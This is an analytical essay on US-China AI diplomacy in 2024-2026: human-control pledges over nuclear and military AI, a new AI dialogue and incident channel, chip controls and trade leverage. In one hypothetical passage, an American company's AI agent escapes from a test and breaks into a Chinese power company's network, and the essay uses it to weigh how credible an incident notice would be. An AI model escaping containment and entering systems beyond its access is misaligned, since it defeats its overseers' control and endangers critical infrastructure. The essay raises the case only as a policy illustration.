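In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the second round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

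The promise was easy to make, and it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government could keep it while using AI to find the other's missile launchers, warn of attacks or recommend targets. Neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check whether the other is keeping the promise. The statement probably does some good anyway, since officials in either country who oppose automation can now cite their president's promise.

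Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it continued after the change of American administration. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that by September 2026 the two governments had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. By contrast, the consultative commission under the ABM Treaty lasted through several presidencies because a ratified treaty required it.

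### "Constructive strategic stability"

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". One contributor to DigiChina's forum on the summit notes that the American government had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" only that February.

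To a nuclear specialist, the phrase refers to first strikes and arms races. The White House fact sheet instead lists trade boards, 200 Boeing aircraft and purchases of farm goods, and does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the agreement to start an AI dialogue, as reported in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

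Xi explained the phrase in September, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He described a relationship in which the two countries mostly cooperate, keep competition "within proper limits" and manage their differences. He also asked Washington to handle Taiwan with caution so that "strategic cooperation" would have a solid foundation.

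The phrase therefore describes how the two governments should get along. The Soviet-American statement of 1990, by contrast, called for removing the incentives for a nuclear first strike. Washington could agree to the 2026 version without admitting that it is vulnerable to China, and Beijing could use it to ask for restraint over Taiwan.

Some Chinese nuclear specialists use a more exact term, asymmetric strategic stability. The idea is that two countries with very unequal arsenals can still be stable if the weaker one is confident that it could retaliate. This would appeal to a country that is behind in AI, because it could be safe without having to catch up. But the idea is much harder to apply to AI, because nobody can say how many months behind is too many, whereas a nuclear planner can estimate how many missiles would survive an attack. The summit texts do not adopt this idea.

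### A dialogue and an incident channel

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers".

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for incidents. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said its next meeting would take place "by November", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and said it would meet "in November".

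The difference in dates hardly matters, but the difference in names is odd. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese officials kept calling it AI. If the two governments can't give the same account of what they agreed to call the technology, they will have trouble with anything that needs exact definitions.

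Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This may be the more useful promise, since soldiers are the most likely to encounter the other side's drones.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, meant to lower the risk of a war that nobody intended. Lonergan argues that they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and that they come with no means of enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control.

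The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects on their warning radars. The 2026 channel does not yet specify what must be reported in this way. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

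Deciding what to report will be difficult. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes another researcher, Sisson, who finds no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any kind of military crisis caused by AI. Officials who can't rank the dangers may report either everything or nothing.

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into the network of a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident. But Washington would also have reason to send that message if it had attacked on purpose.

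How much the message helps depends on how often Beijing thinks Washington would lie. Suppose Chinese officials start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is an accident, and that Washington would always report a real one. If they think it would also call half of its deliberate attacks accidents, the message raises their estimate only to 46%. If they think it would do this for one attack in ten, their estimate rises to 81%. (These numbers are invented.)

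Washington could make its message more believable by shutting the agent down and handing over records of what it had done. But those records would show Beijing how an American model works and perhaps which flaws the agent had exploited, and the company would object. So even a measure that only improves communication works much better with verification, which raises the usual worries about secrets.

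### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
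- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version would be a serious restriction. It would rule out drones that choose their own targets, and perhaps also the automatic guns that some warships use against incoming missiles, which can fire too fast for a sailor to approve each shot.

The other two would restrict almost nothing that armed forces do today. If an admiral orders an attack and 1,000 drones then pick their own targets, a human launched the operation. An officer who approves a strike from a list that software prepared is also involved, even if the list is years out of date. And each government can decide for itself which actions count as "major".

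Bessent's account is also the only detailed one. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for guarding against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump told an American television network that he and Xi had favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

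Most likely, the two leaders agreed on a general principle in conversation and Bessent made it sound more detailed than it was. The principle is still a small step beyond Lima, because it extends the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to conventional war. Even if China confirmed it, neither country could tell from outside whether a person had made a particular decision.

That same day Trump and Xi held talks with Vladimir Putin, the first time the three had met. The meeting lasted a little over an hour, and they spent part of it discussing nuclear arms. According to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026), the meeting might become either a turning point or a forgotten photo opportunity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to deal with unfinished business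 on tariffs.

### Talking while competing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the best chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own.

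The chip controls are the only measure in these three years that limits anyone's AI capability, and China did not agree to them. They probably make a negotiated limit harder to reach, because Chinese officials will reasonably suspect that any American proposal to cap computing power is an extension of those controls. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs could strain improving relations.

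Trump has been reluctant to add any guardrails to AI. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in September Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. His position leaves room for an agreement on how armies use AI, but very little for one that limits how capable AI becomes.

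Bessent, who has done most of the negotiating, has said that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. In November he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He also said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He meant this as reassurance, but if that is so, the agreement can't do much to slow the competition.

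### How Beijing describes it

Chinese officials have supported human control over AI more consistently than American ones. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage the global strategic balance. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a danger to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. The phrase "human control" may suit Beijing because it can also mean control by the party.

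Beijing also has an interest in restraint that has little to do with safety, since a ceiling would bind the United States first. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which was very likely a complaint about chip controls. Xi's government has the same ambition to win. According to Lonergan, its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

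Chinese scholars outside government tend to expect modest results. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, such as exchanges on model testing and joint exercises for AI accidents. The same scholar warns that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, the danger the incident channel should address. An article in the online magazine China-US Focus argues that military AI can fail, and so threatens a country's own performance in battle as well as its rival's.

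Xiao argues that the United States and China need to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other, before they can build confidence on military AI. The Cold War suggests otherwise. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline while the dilemma was at its worst, because they had just come close to war over Cuba.

### A bargain from ahead and a bargain from exposure

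Bessent's explanation of why talks were possible is plausible but incomplete. A government confident of its lead can talk without fearing that time spent on safety will lose it the race. But it does not want to give up that lead, even though its rival would not agree to freeze the gap. The two countries have instead agreed on hotlines, dialogues and general rules about human control, which are acceptable to both.

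In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defenses, because neither expected them to stop the other's missiles. The closest thing to that mutual vulnerability between the United States and China today is in trade. American companies control the best AI chips, and China controls most of the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and missiles. Each government restricted the other's supplies in 2025 and suffered in return.

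The truce that followed has been more substantive than the AI agreements. By the time of the Beijing summit, the United States had eased some of its chip controls and China had suspended its restrictions on rare earths until November 2026. The two sides have since worked out reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods each but have not yet finished them. One contributor to the DigiChina forum describes the new trade bodies as a way to address "mutual vulnerabilities", and another thinks regular negotiations might help prevent "surprise attacks" on the truce.

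The comparison is imperfect because tariffs are much easier to count than AI models. Neither side has accepted its exposure, either. China is trying to make its own chips, and Bessent speaks of the need to "de-risk". But both efforts will take years, and until then each government has a reason for restraint that it lacks in AI.

Bessent's remark about cyberattacks shows that Washington is close to admitting a similar vulnerability in AI. If Chinese models can already do enough harm to worry the Treasury secretary, the American lead has not made the country safe. Bessent concluded that the United States should stay further ahead. A Soviet official in 1967 might have concluded the same about missile defence, where Moscow led, but Moscow changed its mind once that lead had lost its value. If the American lead in AI shrank, Washington might also become more willing to bargain, or it might race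 harder.
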